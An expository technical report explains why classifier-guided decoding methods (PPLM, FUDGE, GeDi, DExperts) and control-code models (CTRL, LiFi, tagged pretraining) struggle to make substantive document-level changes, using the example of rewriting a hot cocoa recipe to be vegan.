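# Why attribute classifiers and control codes struggle to change the substance of a whole document

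## What it means to steer a model towards a change of substance

Controllable text generation means making a language model's output have a property chosen beforehand, such as a cheerful tone, a given topic or the absence of insults. Two approaches from 2019 became common points of comparison for later work. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a language model as it generated text, using an attribute classifier, which is a model or word list that estimates how likely a text is to have the property. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on text preceded by control codes, which are labels such as "Reviews" or "Horror" that a user can enter to get text of that kind.

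Demonstrations of such methods mostly concerned mood, topic and manner. In *Substance over Style*, Hegel, Rao and colleagues (2020) instead tried to rewrite recipes to fit dietary restrictions, and they reported that neither approach did well. The reason isn't obvious, because the probability theory behind both approaches applies to any property a text can have, ingredients as much as tone.

### One token at a time

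A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the prefix (the part of the document written so far) and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of a whole document $x_{1:n}$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

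$$p(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it requires no assumptions about language. In practice, though, the model fixes each token before it generates the later ones. If the first step of a recipe puts a pint of milk in the pot, every later step has to be consistent with that.

Conditioning on a property $a$ means throwing away every document that lacks the property and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The chain rule still holds, with $a$ added to each factor:

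$$p(x_{1:n} \mid a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a)$$

Steering a model means sampling from this second product using only a base model, the language model before any steering, which supplies just the first. One way to do this is rejection sampling, which lets the base model write complete documents and keeps those that pass. Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that this method is correct in principle but may be very inefficient in practice. If one in a thousand of the base model's cocoa recipes is vegan, it takes a thousand drafts on average to get a vegan one.

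### The cocoa recipe

Hegel and colleagues use the running example of a hot cocoa recipe that somebody wants to make vegan. In the original, the cook mixes cocoa powder, sugar, salt and milk in a pot and heats them for five or six minutes. The cook then adds heavy cream and vanilla extract, heats the mixture for another three or four minutes without letting it boil, pours the cocoa into mugs and adds toppings.

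Replacing "milk" with "coconut milk" in the opening step leaves the heavy cream, and quite possibly whipped cream or marshmallows among the toppings. It also leaves timings and quantities worked out for dairy. Hegel and colleagues note that the swap may require changing these, as well as the cooking techniques and the toppings or spices. *Assistive Recipe Editing through Critiquing* (Antognini, Faltings and colleagues, 2022) gives a second example, in which the knock-on changes are more obvious. A cook who replaces the chicken in a stir fry with tofu has to press the tofu, marinate it for less time and partly cook it in advance. The chicken version has no step that corresponds to pressing, so word-for-word replacement could not produce one.

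A constraint of this sort is substantive because it changes what the document says, often in several sentences that depend on one another. A stylistic constraint changes only how the document says it, as when someone rewrites the cocoa recipe for children or in a chattier voice. The two kinds can overlap. Hegel and colleagues count a new reading level as stylistic, yet one of their examples of a substantive rewrite is a lesson plan adapted to a different school grade, which presumably involves both.

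Much of the field has treated control as a matter of style. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe control as an ability separate from a model's knowledge and reasoning, concerned with how information is expressed. Topic control fits that description badly, since a text about football and a text about bond yields differ in more than style. Even sentiment fits it only loosely. When Dathathri and colleagues had a model continue the words "The potato", the unsteered output discussed seasonal vegetables and garlic mash, while the output steered towards negative sentiment included a warning that potatoes make people fat and can kill them. The two outputs made different claims about potatoes, which was not a problem because there was no existing article whose claims the model was supposed to keep.

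In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) distinguish syntactic constraints, which can be written as formal rules about which tokens may appear where, from semantic ones, which need a judge that reads the whole text. This distinction differs from the one between style and substance, since politeness is semantic in their sense but stylistic in the sense used here. The vegan constraint is partly syntactic ("the words *heavy cream* never appear") and partly semantic ("the heating times suit coconut milk"). Yang and Klein call a constraint prefix-checkable if one can guarantee it by never choosing a word that immediately breaks it. A ban on listed animal products comes close to that, so the narrow version of "vegan" is easier to enforce than formality. The cocoa example is difficult because so much else has to change along with the banned words.

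### Sentences, documents and sources

Two further differences separate the cocoa task from the tasks on which researchers built most steering methods.

One difficulty is size. A letter is formal if every sentence in it is formal, so a system can rewrite each sentence separately. Hegel and colleagues observe that most work on changing a text's attributes has stayed at the sentence level, and that systems for whole documents have typically succeeded by treating each sentence independently. This works less well for the cocoa recipe. The instruction to heat the pot without boiling it contains no animal product, so it would pass a check of that sentence alone, but it may be wrong for the new liquid. Whether the heavy cream needs a rich replacement or can be left out depends on what went into the pot two steps earlier.

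It also matters whether the model starts from a source document. A model that writes from scratch can satisfy "vegan" by choosing a dish that never had any dairy in it. Document-level rewriting rules this out, because the result has to remain a version of the original. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, reserve *condition* for a testable statement about the input and *constraint* for a testable statement about the output. Rewriting a cocoa recipe to be vegan involves both, since the old recipe is a condition and the diet is a constraint.

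Antognini and colleagues set out three demands on an edited recipe and measure each separately. The recipe must meet the user's constraint, which is usually called adherence, and stay similar to the original, which is usually called closeness to source. It must also be coherent, which for them means that a cook can follow it and that the steps use the listed ingredients. Papers measure adherence differently. Antognini and colleagues count the share of recipes that correctly include or exclude an ingredient, whereas Hegel and colleagues count the share of ingredients that obey the diet. If a recipe's only violation is a spoonful of cream, the whole recipe fails under the first measure, but only one ingredient fails under the second.

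Each demand can fail while the others hold. Returning the dairy recipe untouched gives perfect closeness and a coherent text, but the dairy remains. When Antognini and colleagues had the language model BART add kale to a recipe for cherry tomato confit, it produced a cocktail of rum, cream, pineapple juice, strawberries and kale. The result contains kale and one could follow the steps, but it is no longer a confit. Mechanical replacement keeps nearly every word of the source and removes the unwanted ingredient, but the rule-based substitutions that Hegel and colleagues tried occasionally yield a nonsensical ingredient such as "goat soymilk".

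### The identity behind classifier steering

Write $x$ for the prefix, $y$ for a candidate next token and $a$ for the property. The probability that the next token is $y$ *and* the document has the property can be factored in two ways:

$$p(y, a \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y) = p(a \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, a)$$

Dividing through by $p(a \mid x)$ gives the quantity that steering needs:

$$p(y \mid x, a) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y)}{p(a \mid x)}$$

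The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so one can leave it out and rescale at the end:

$$p(y \mid x, a) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, y)$$

The base model provides $p(y \mid x)$, so we only need $p(a \mid x, y)$, the probability of the property given the prefix followed by the new token. Using an outside score to change the base model's next-token probabilities is called guided decoding.

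It is easy to misread $p(a \mid x, y)$ as a verdict on the text so far. The property belongs to the finished document, so the term is a forecast. It gives the chance that the document will turn out to have the property once the base model has written the rest. Ahmed and colleagues make this explicit by expanding the term as an average over every possible continuation $z$:

$$p(a \mid x, y) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, y)\, \phi_a(x, y, z)$$

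Here $\phi_a$ is 1 if the complete text has the property and 0 if it doesn't, or a value in between if the judge is less certain.

As an invented numerical example of what the forecast does, suppose the prefix is "In a medium pot, mix together cocoa powder, sugar, salt and" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Base model's probability | Chance the finished recipe is vegan | Product | Steered probability |
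|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| water | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.39 |
| oat | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.52 |

In the "water" row, the text so far is entirely vegan, so a classifier judging only that text would rate "water" and "oat" equally. The forecast for "water" is only 0.30 because a base model that has learned from ordinary recipes will probably add cream two steps later. After "oat", the model has begun a dairy-free recipe and will more often continue with one. Yang and Klein stress that their own classifier reads a prefix but predicts a property of the completed text. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which applies their method to the difficulty of conversation, concludes that a standard off-the-shelf classifier is unsuitable, because predicting a future attribute is a different task from labelling a text.

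The general name for this forecast is the value function. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define it as the expected reward of the fully written response when the base model continues from the prefix:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{base model}}\big[\, r(x, z) \,\big]$$

The reward $r$ is any score for a finished document. If it is 1 for a vegan recipe and 0 otherwise, $V(x)$ equals $p(a \mid x)$. The value of an unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the value of a finished document is its reward. In the table, that average is the sum of the products, 0.154, which is the chance of a vegan recipe before the next token is chosen. The identity above multiplies the base probability by $V$, whereas Mudgal and colleagues multiply it by $e^{\lambda V}$, with $\lambda$ setting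 the strength. They solve a slightly different problem, trading off reward against drift from the base model, but it requires the same kind of forecast. Current work on searching through chains of reasoning requires it too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that when a search commits to one prefix and draws one completion from it, the best possible score for a prefix is the expected utility of its completions.

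Nobody can compute the sum over continuations directly. CTRL has a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, and the recipes in Recipe1M, the collection that Antognini and colleagues used, average 166 words. Even at one token per word, that makes about $10^{896}$ possible texts. There is also no known shortcut when the judge is a neural network, because one cannot efficiently update its score for a longer text by processing only the newest token, as Ahmed and colleagues explain. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround for constraints that one can write as a formal pattern. Ityields an exact sum for a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model trained to imitate the language model, but not for the language model itself.

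Both 2019 approaches approximate $p(y \mid x, a)$. The classifier approach estimates how well the text matches the property and combines that estimate with the base model's probabilities. The control code approach skips this factorisation, because a model trained on labelled text estimates $p(y \mid x, \text{code})$ directly. In Gârbacea and Mei's terms, a control code turns a constraint on the output into a condition on the input.

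For rewriting, the source document $s$ has to enter as well, and it enters every term:

$$p(y \mid x, s, a) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x, s)\; p(a \mid x, y, s)$$

Yang and Klein allow for such an input but drop it from their notation for brevity, noting that a formal English translation is pointless if it loses the meaning of the Spanish. In the full form, the classifier's term affects only adherence, while closeness to source and coherence depend on $p(y \mid x, s)$. Suppose the base model is given the dairy recipe and assigns a well-adjusted coconut version ten times the probability of a careless one that keeps the old timings. Both are vegan, so $\phi_a$ is 1 for both, and exact conditioning leaves the odds at ten to one. Exact steering could therefore produce a good vegan cocoa, with adjusted timings, provided the base model already assigns good recipes a higher probability than careless ones.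 Without $s$ in $p(y \mid x, s)$, the formula still yields vegan recipes, but nothing ties them to the original cocoa.

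## Steering with an attribute classifier

Nobody can compute the forecast $p(a \mid x, y)$ exactly, so practical methods estimate it. Four such methods, PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, appeared between 2019 and 2021. They differ in how they obtain the estimate and where they apply it. All four date from the time of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the figures below come from versions of GPT-2 with between 345 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't show how steering would perform on a current model.

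### PPLM: changing the hidden states

Dathathri and colleagues introduced PPLM, and Hegel and colleagues later tried it on recipes. The base model, GPT-2, stores a set of vectors for each token of the prefix and uses them to predict what comes next. PPLM changes the stored vectors but not the words of the prefix, so the same words lead to different predictions.

Write $H$ for the stored vectors and $\Delta H$ for the alteration, which starts at zero. For each new token, the software does the following:

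1. It uses the attribute classifier to estimate $\log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)$, the log-probability that the text has property $a$.
2. It computes the gradient of that quantity, which is the direction in which a small change to $\Delta H$ raises it fastest, and takes a step in that direction.
3. It repeats these two operations, three to ten times in all.
4. It runs the base model on the altered vectors and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

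The step has the form

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength setting and $\gamma$ determines how far the software evens out long and short gradients. On its own, this would soon push the text towards strings that score highly but make no sense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from the base model's. They also drew each token from a blend of the steered probabilities $\tilde p$ and the original $p$, proportional to $\tilde p^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}$, with $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95.

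The simplest classifier is a bag of words, a list of terms typical of a topic. It needs no training, because its score is just the total probability that the next token is on the list:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{w \in \text{list}} p(w \mid x)$$

The alternative is a trained single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per property. Its input is the average of the base model's hidden states. Both versions look only one token ahead, and a later section explains why such scores can mislead.

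To test topic steering, Dathathri and colleagues used seven word lists and 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused on". Human judges rated 11.1% of the unsteered texts and 46.9% of the steered ones as on topic, while the average fluency rating fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. Steering also brought in related words that were not on the list. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word in the sample that was on the list.

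For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier trained on film reviews, and the contribution of the gradient steps is less clear. Steering raised the share of texts with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6% but lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79. Generating ten unsteered texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest reached 41.5%, with a fluency of 3.65. Combining steering with selection gave 73.7%. Selection alone did little for topics, where it reached 15.8%. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the base model produces the property without steering. It writes negative sentences fairly often, so a batch of ten is likely to contain one.

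They also tried a baseline closer to the identity in the previous section. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the classifier's score for the text up to and including that token. Judges found the intended sentiment in only 18.9% of these texts, compared with 61.1% for the full PPLM method. The formula was right, but the classifier had learned to label complete review sentences, so its score for an unfinished text did not predict how the text would end.

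### FUDGE: a classifier trained on prefixes

Yang and Klein kept the product but trained the classifier differently. They cut each labelled text at every position and gave every resulting prefix the label of the whole text. The prefix "In a medium pot, mix together cocoa powder" mentions nothing non-vegan, but it would be labelled "not vegan" in every training recipe that later adds cream. From many recipes, the classifier learns how often each kind of beginning leads to a vegan recipe.

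At each step, the software appends each of the base model's 200 most probable next tokens to the prefix, scores the results with the classifier, multiplies the scores by the base probabilities and rescales. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein trained the classifier on ten million texts written by GPT-2, which brings its estimate close to the value function, since that function depends on how the base model would continue. For formality, they trained it on human-written English, so its estimate reflects how people finish sentences rather than how the base model does.

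In its pure form FUDGE has no strength setting. One could multiply the classifier's output by a constant, but Yang and Klein declined to because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. Topic control does have one. They described a topic by a list of $N$ words, estimated for each word $w_j$ the probability that it would appear later in the text, and added

$$\frac{k}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(w_j \text{ appears later} \mid x, y)$$

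to the base model's log-probability for token $y$. The number $k$ stands for how many listed words a text should contain to count as on topic, and they set it to 4.

FUDGE's poetry test shows what looking ahead can achieve. Given the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the model had to write a second line with ten syllables in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the lines, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and none for PPLM. One successful line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" would have fitted grammatically after the seventh syllable, but the steered model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

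To test topic control, Yang and Klein generated 420 samples of 80 tokens each, less than half the length of an average recipe in Recipe1M. They counted words related to the topic but missing from the topic's word list, so that repeating listed words would not raise the score. The average text contained 0.59 such words with FUDGE, 0.48 with PPLM and 0.22 without steering. In a direct comparison, human judges rated 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic and 45% of PPLM's.

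FUDGE did much better with the product than the sentiment baseline in the PPLM experiments did, as one would expect if training on prefixes matters. But the two tests controlled different properties and used different classifiers and measures, so they don't show that training on prefixes caused the difference.

### GeDi: two conditional models and Bayes' rule

Scoring 200 candidates is cheap only when the classifier is small. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary with a large one. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on labelled text with a control code in front, one code for the desired property $a$ and another for its opposite $\bar a$. Such a model gives the probability of any text under either code. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into a classification:

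$$p(a \mid x, y) = \frac{P(x, y \mid a)}{P(x, y \mid a) + P(x, y \mid \bar a)}$$

An ordinary classifier would have to process each candidate token separately. The conditional model outputs probabilities for all next tokens at once, so it needs only one pass per code. The software then draws from

$$p_\omega(y \mid x, a) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, y)^{\omega}$$

with $\omega = 30$ in most of the experiments. That exponent is less drastic than it looks, because Krause and colleagues first divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which reduces the effect of any single token. A further filter removes tokens with low classification scores.

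Comparing two codes also cancels out what their training texts have in common. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and negative codes, so the word hardly affects the ratio. In a test on openings of book chapters, annotators thought that 55% of the texts written directly by the positive film-review model resembled film reviews. When the same model steered a larger GPT-2, 2% of the texts did, and the positivity rating was 3.85 out of 5, up from 3.18 for unsteered text.

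Judges' relevance ratings rose for all four news topics, for example from 1.31 to 3.81 out of 5 for sport, with at most a small loss of linguistic quality. Krause and colleagues combined the usual next-token loss with a loss for misclassifying whole texts, which raised the share of outputs that an external classifier assigned to the requested topic from 61% to 74%.

Krause and colleagues also trained conditional models on natural language inference, the task of telling whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. This is the closest any of the four papers came to a property of substance. PPLM's small classifier did poorly on the task, while GeDi's nearly matched BERT, a strong classifier of the time. But Krause and colleagues used these models only to classify and to write text directly, and did not report using them to steer another model towards a contradiction.

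### DExperts: adding and subtracting predictions

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the explicit classification. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the desired property (the expert) and another on text with the opposite property (the anti-expert). At each step they took the logits of all three models, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and combined them as $z + \beta(z^+ - z^-)$. In terms of probabilities:

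$$\tilde p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta}$$

The researchers discarded the base model's least likely tokens before combining its predictions with those of the experts, so the experts could not bring back a word that made no sense in context.

The formula is closely related to GeDi's. Let $r$ be the ratio in brackets for a candidate token, and $R$ the same ratio for the whole prefix. Ignoring the adjustment for length, GeDi's classification score is $Rr/(1+Rr)$. If the prefix strongly appears to lack the desired attribute, with $R = 0.01$, a token with $r = 2$ scores almost twice as high as one with $r = 1$, much as in DExperts. If the prefix already appears to have the attribute, with $R = 100$, the scores are 0.995 and 0.990, so the steering nearly stops. DExperts steers just as strongly whatever the prefix.

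Liu and colleagues tested continuations of up to 20 tokens, about a sentence. For toxicity, they set $\beta$ to 2.0 and measured how often an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic. It did so for 52.0% of prompts with plain GPT-2, 51.8% with PPLM, 21.7% with GeDi and 12.8% with DExperts. For sentiment, they set $\beta$ to 3.2. From neutral prompts, 94% of continuations were positive with DExperts, 86% with GeDi and 53% with PPLM, compared with 50% without steering. From prompts that plain GPT-2 had always continued negatively, only 36% of continuations were positive with DExperts.

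PPLM's poor results need some qualification. Because the method was so slow, Liu and colleagues chose its toxicity settings using just twenty prompts, could not repeat the search for sentiment, and ran it on a tenth of the prompts. This report covers independent re-evaluations of these methods later.

### What each method needs

Krause and colleagues timed the generation of 256-token texts with the largest GPT-2. Each token took 0.060 seconds unsteered, 0.095 seconds with GeDi and 3.1 seconds with PPLM. At that rate PPLM would take more than eight minutes to write a recipe of average length. Liu and colleagues timed 20-token continuations with a smaller GPT-2 and found an even larger gap. The ratios in the table come from these two studies.

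| Method | What must be trained | Strength in the main tests | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Nothing for a word list; about 1,000 parameters per property for a classifier | Step size 0.01 for topics, 0.03 for sentiment | 3 to 10 gradient steps; 52 to 270 times the unsteered time |
| FUDGE | A small recurrent network, on labelled prefixes | None for poetry and formality; $k = 4$ for topics | One base-model pass, plus the classifier on 200 candidates |
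| GeDi | A 345-million-parameter model, on texts of both classes | Exponent 30 | Two passes of the guide; 1.6 to 2.9 times the unsteered time |
| DExperts | Two models of 124 to 774 million parameters, one per class | 2.0 for toxicity, 3.2 for sentiment | Two passes of the experts; 2.0 to 3.6 times the unsteered time |

Yang and Klein report only a total time for FUDGE. It generated their 420 topic samples in 15 minutes, or roughly 0.03 seconds per token, while PPLM took a few hours.

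Training data was not a major obstacle for the properties tested. Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level with experts trained on roughly 650 comments, and the training took three minutes on one graphics processor. PPLM needs access to the base model's hidden states, which it reads and changes, whereas the other three methods need only its next-token probabilities and a shared vocabulary. DExperts reduced the toxicity measure for a version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens.

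### Strength against fluency

In all of these experiments, stronger steering produced more of the desired property but worse text. The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a separate language model, and lower values normally mean smoother text. When Yang and Klein raised $k$ from 2 to 8, the number of related topic words per text rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity rose from 38.6 to 56.5. Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency as they varied the steering strength from −3.4 to 3.4. They chose 3.2 because beyond that point, further losses of fluency brought smaller and smaller gains in sentiment. At that setting, perplexity for positive steering was 45.8, compared with 29.3 for plain GPT-2.

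PPLM could fail more abruptly. Dathathri and colleagues steered continuations of "The potato" towards science at nine different strengths. At 0.01 the model wrote a coherent but false report about the health risks of potatoes. At 0.05 the text broke down after one sentence into the repeated word "experiment", and at 0.1 it did so almost at once. Some samples collapsed at 0.03, though in the examples shown, switching off the steering after 20 tokens prevented this. Odd pairings of opening and topic, such as potatoes and religion, needed a strength of 0.02 or 0.03, so the range of usable strengths was narrowest where the attribute fitted the text least well.

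Perplexity can fail to reveal this kind of collapse. Yang and Klein tried a crude baseline that adds a fixed bonus to every word on the topic list. Doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 made the model repeat the listed words endlessly, and the proportion of distinct words fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Yet perplexity improved from 34.7 to 14.5, because repetition is easy to predict.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues still listed reduced fluency among the main problems of controllable generation. But steering can damage more than a recipe's fluency. A recipe can read well and produce a bad drink, and neither perplexity nor a fluency rating would detect that.

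### Milk, coconut or water

This can happen with a single token. In an invented example, the cocoa recipe has reached "mix together cocoa powder, sugar, salt and", and a vegan classifier scores three possible continuations.

| Next token | Base model's probability | Classifier's score | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| coconut | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.18 |
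| water | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.74 |

Steering has lowered the probability of "milk" from 0.70 to 0.08, as the formula implies, and the model will most likely write "water". If the classifier also keeps cream out of the later steps, the finished recipe will be vegan. But the drink will be thin, because milk would have given it body and fat, and water provides neither.

The classifier has made no error here. Its score estimates whether the recipe will be vegan, and cocoa made with water is as vegan as cocoa made with coconut milk. The score doesn't represent what the milk was for, so knowledge of what makes a good substitute has to come from the base model, whose probability is the only other term in the product. In this example, that probability is five times higher for water than for coconut, perhaps because many cocoa recipes use water and few use coconut milk. If the base model instead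 gave coconut 0.25 and water 0.05, the same classifier scores would give coconut a steered probability of 0.79.

Turning up the classifier's strength favors coconut only because the invented classifier happens to score it slightly higher than water. If we raise the classifier's score to the power $\omega$, the odds of coconut against water become $0.2 \times 1.2^{\omega}$, and coconut overtakes water once $\omega$ reaches about 9. If the two scores were swapped, more strength would make water more certain. High strength can also make absurd tokens likely. If the base model gives "tofu" a probability of 0.0001 at this point and the classifier scores it 0.95, then at $\omega = 30$ tofu is about 1,900 times as likely as coconut. DExperts would rule tofu out beforehand, because it discards tokens with very low probability under the base model, but this does not help in choosing between coconut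 and water.

A more promising reply is to add a second classifier. Yang and Klein combined separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending by adding their log-probabilities, and one could likewise combine "vegan" with "rich". If the second classifier scores milk at 0.9, coconut at 0.8 and water at 0.1, coconut becomes the most likely choice, with a probability of 0.49. But somebody has to know beforehand that the milk contributed richness. Eggs bind a cake and gelatine sets a jelly, so each ingredient would need its own classifier. Adding log-probabilities also assumes that the properties are independent given the text, which Yang and Klein thought reasonable for metre and rhyme. In ordinary recipes, however, much of the richness comes from dairy, so vegan recipes tend to be less rich.

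Liang and colleagues state the underlying assumption in general terms. They picture texts as points in an ideal space where attributes such as sentiment and safety lie along separate dimensions, so control means moving a text along one dimension while leaving the others unchanged. This is a fair approximation for the tone of a review, but it doesn't fit the milk in the cocoa. The milk is the animal product, the liquid and the main source of fat, so changing the first affects the other two.

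When Krause and colleagues steered GPT-2 away from toxicity, some of the texts were very short and broke off in mid-sentence. They explained that a text cannot safely count as non-toxic until it is over, so ending early improved the score. An unfinished sentence met the constraint, and nothing in the classifier's score penalized it for being unfinished. The researchers corrected the problem by building in a prior assumption that the text was harmless.

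### When there is a source text

In nearly all of these tests, the model continued a short opening. Two of the papers also report steering a model that had a source text to follow.

Yang and Klein used FUDGE to steer a system that translates informal Spanish conversation into English, to make the English more formal. They measured how well the outputs matched formal reference translations with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. With a translation model already adapted to this kind of conversation, steering raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 and barely changed BLEU, from 22.0 to 22.2. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU to 9.6, because the rewrites lost the original meaning. FUDGE kept the content, but the gain in formality was modest, and many of its edits only corrected punctuation or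 capital letters.

The translation model had access to the Spanish, but the formality classifier did not. Yang and Klein justified this by assuming that formality is independent of what the speaker said. The corresponding assumption would be false for the vegan cocoa. If the source recipe calls for heavy cream in its second step, a rewrite that follows it closely is more likely to contain cream. The forecast after "water" should therefore be lower, but a classifier that never receives the source cannot make that correction.

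Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting existing sentences on a small scale. They replaced the base model with BART, which takes the original sentence as input, and steered it with their sentiment experts, which received only the output so far. In the first of their three examples, "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment", which keeps the sentence structure and reverses the claim. In the second, a sentence about loving to see cats play with yarn ended with the cats playing with "rotten cereal". In the third, a complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff, steered towards the positive, became "A very nice restaurant", which mentions neither the food nor the staff. They concluded that rewriting would need further innovation, even for single sentences and a property as simple as sentiment.

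## Steering with control codes

The methods in the previous section leave the base model unchanged and adjust its predictions from outside. Control codes instead make the property part of training, so the model needs no separate prediction of how the document will turn out. The drawback is that the model can learn what a code means only from the training texts labeled with it.

### How CTRL was trained

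Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. The text included Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, news, Amazon reviews, posts from 45 Reddit forums and translated parliamentary debates. The control codes came from information that already accompanied the text, chiefly its source, so the researchers didn't need annotators. For example, Amazon reviews got the code "Reviews", and posts from a forum for scary stories got "Horror".

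They treated the data as one long stream, cut it into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, and put the code for the source at the front of every sequence. A book therefore repeats its code every few hundred words. The model handles the code like any other token, and training minimizes the usual next-token loss with the code $c$ added to the context:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i^k \mid x_{1:i-1}^k, c^k)$$

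Here $k$ indexes the training sequences and $i$ indexes the tokens in each. To use the model, a user types a code, optionally adds an opening, and lets the model continue.

| Kind of code | Example | Text that carried it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Horror | Posts from the forum r/nosleep |
| Detail added after the source | Rating: 1.0 | One-star Amazon reviews |
| Web address | An address containing an outlet, a date and a headline | The web page at that address |
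| Task | Translation | Sentences followed by their translations |

In the samples Keskar and colleagues published, the model continued the opening "A knife" with a stabbing under the control code "Horror" and with a satisfied customer's review under "Reviews". A web address, even an invented one, allowed finer control. Given a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address was dated 2007, and about Trump and May when it was dated 2018.

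The researchers also combined codes. When they gave the model the "Diet" code and an opening formatted as English–German translation, it produced alternating English and German sentences about losing weight. With the "Politics" code and a French opening, it continued in French, although they had found no such text in that code's training data. The samples are striking, but the paper doesn't report how often a code had the intended effect.

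To stop the model repeating itself during sampling, they divided the score of every token it had already used by about 1.2. This lowers a score of 12 to 10, which at ordinary sampling settings cuts the token's odds by a factor of about seven. The penalty may help an essay, but it could hurt a recipe, which has to keep repeating the names of ingredients such as coconut milk.

### Graded codes from a classifier

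Each of CTRL's codes either applies to a text or doesn't, so a review that calls a film the best ever made and one that calls it a decent way to kill time could both count as positive. Shi, Cai and Yang (2024) replaced such labels with numbers in *LiFi*. They trained an attribute classifier on a small labelled collection, ran it over a larger unlabelled one, and used its raw score for each property as the code. A news article about an athlete's business plans can then score highly on both sport and business.

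They also left the base model's own parameters unchanged. Each property has its own adapters, which are small networks inserted into every layer, and the model blends their outputs with weights

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(c_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j / T)}$$

where $c_k$ is the score for property $k$ and $T$ is a learned setting that makes the blend sharper or softer. To request a property, the user sets its score to a positive number $\alpha$ and the others to zero. A larger $\alpha$ steers more strongly. In the main comparison the adapters added about 4% to the size of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, and generation took 1.4 times as long.

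LiFi's lead over the other methods was largest when the prompt opposed the target attribute. Given negative openings, it wrote positive continuations 88% of the time, compared with 43% for FUDGE and 38% for DExperts. But the sentiment continuations were only 30 tokens long, and even the longest continuations in any of the tests, at 70 tokens, were less than half the length of an average recipe in Recipe1M.

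### Tags inside the training text

A code at the front of a long text can only describe the text as a whole. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues instead tagged each sentence or line of Python as "good" or "bad". An automatic scorer rated sentences for toxicity or personal information and lines of Python for style-guide violations, and the tag depended on whether the rating passed a threshold. The model learned from both kinds of text, and users requested the better kind by starting with the "good" tag. In the toxicity and personal-information tests, the researchers blocked both tags during generation so that only the opening tag steered the text, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which reprints the work. For Python, the model could write a new "good" tag before each line.

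The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tagged training data. The models had 124 million parameters and wrote at most 128 tokens, and the same scorer was used to tag the training data and grade the output. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence or line worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

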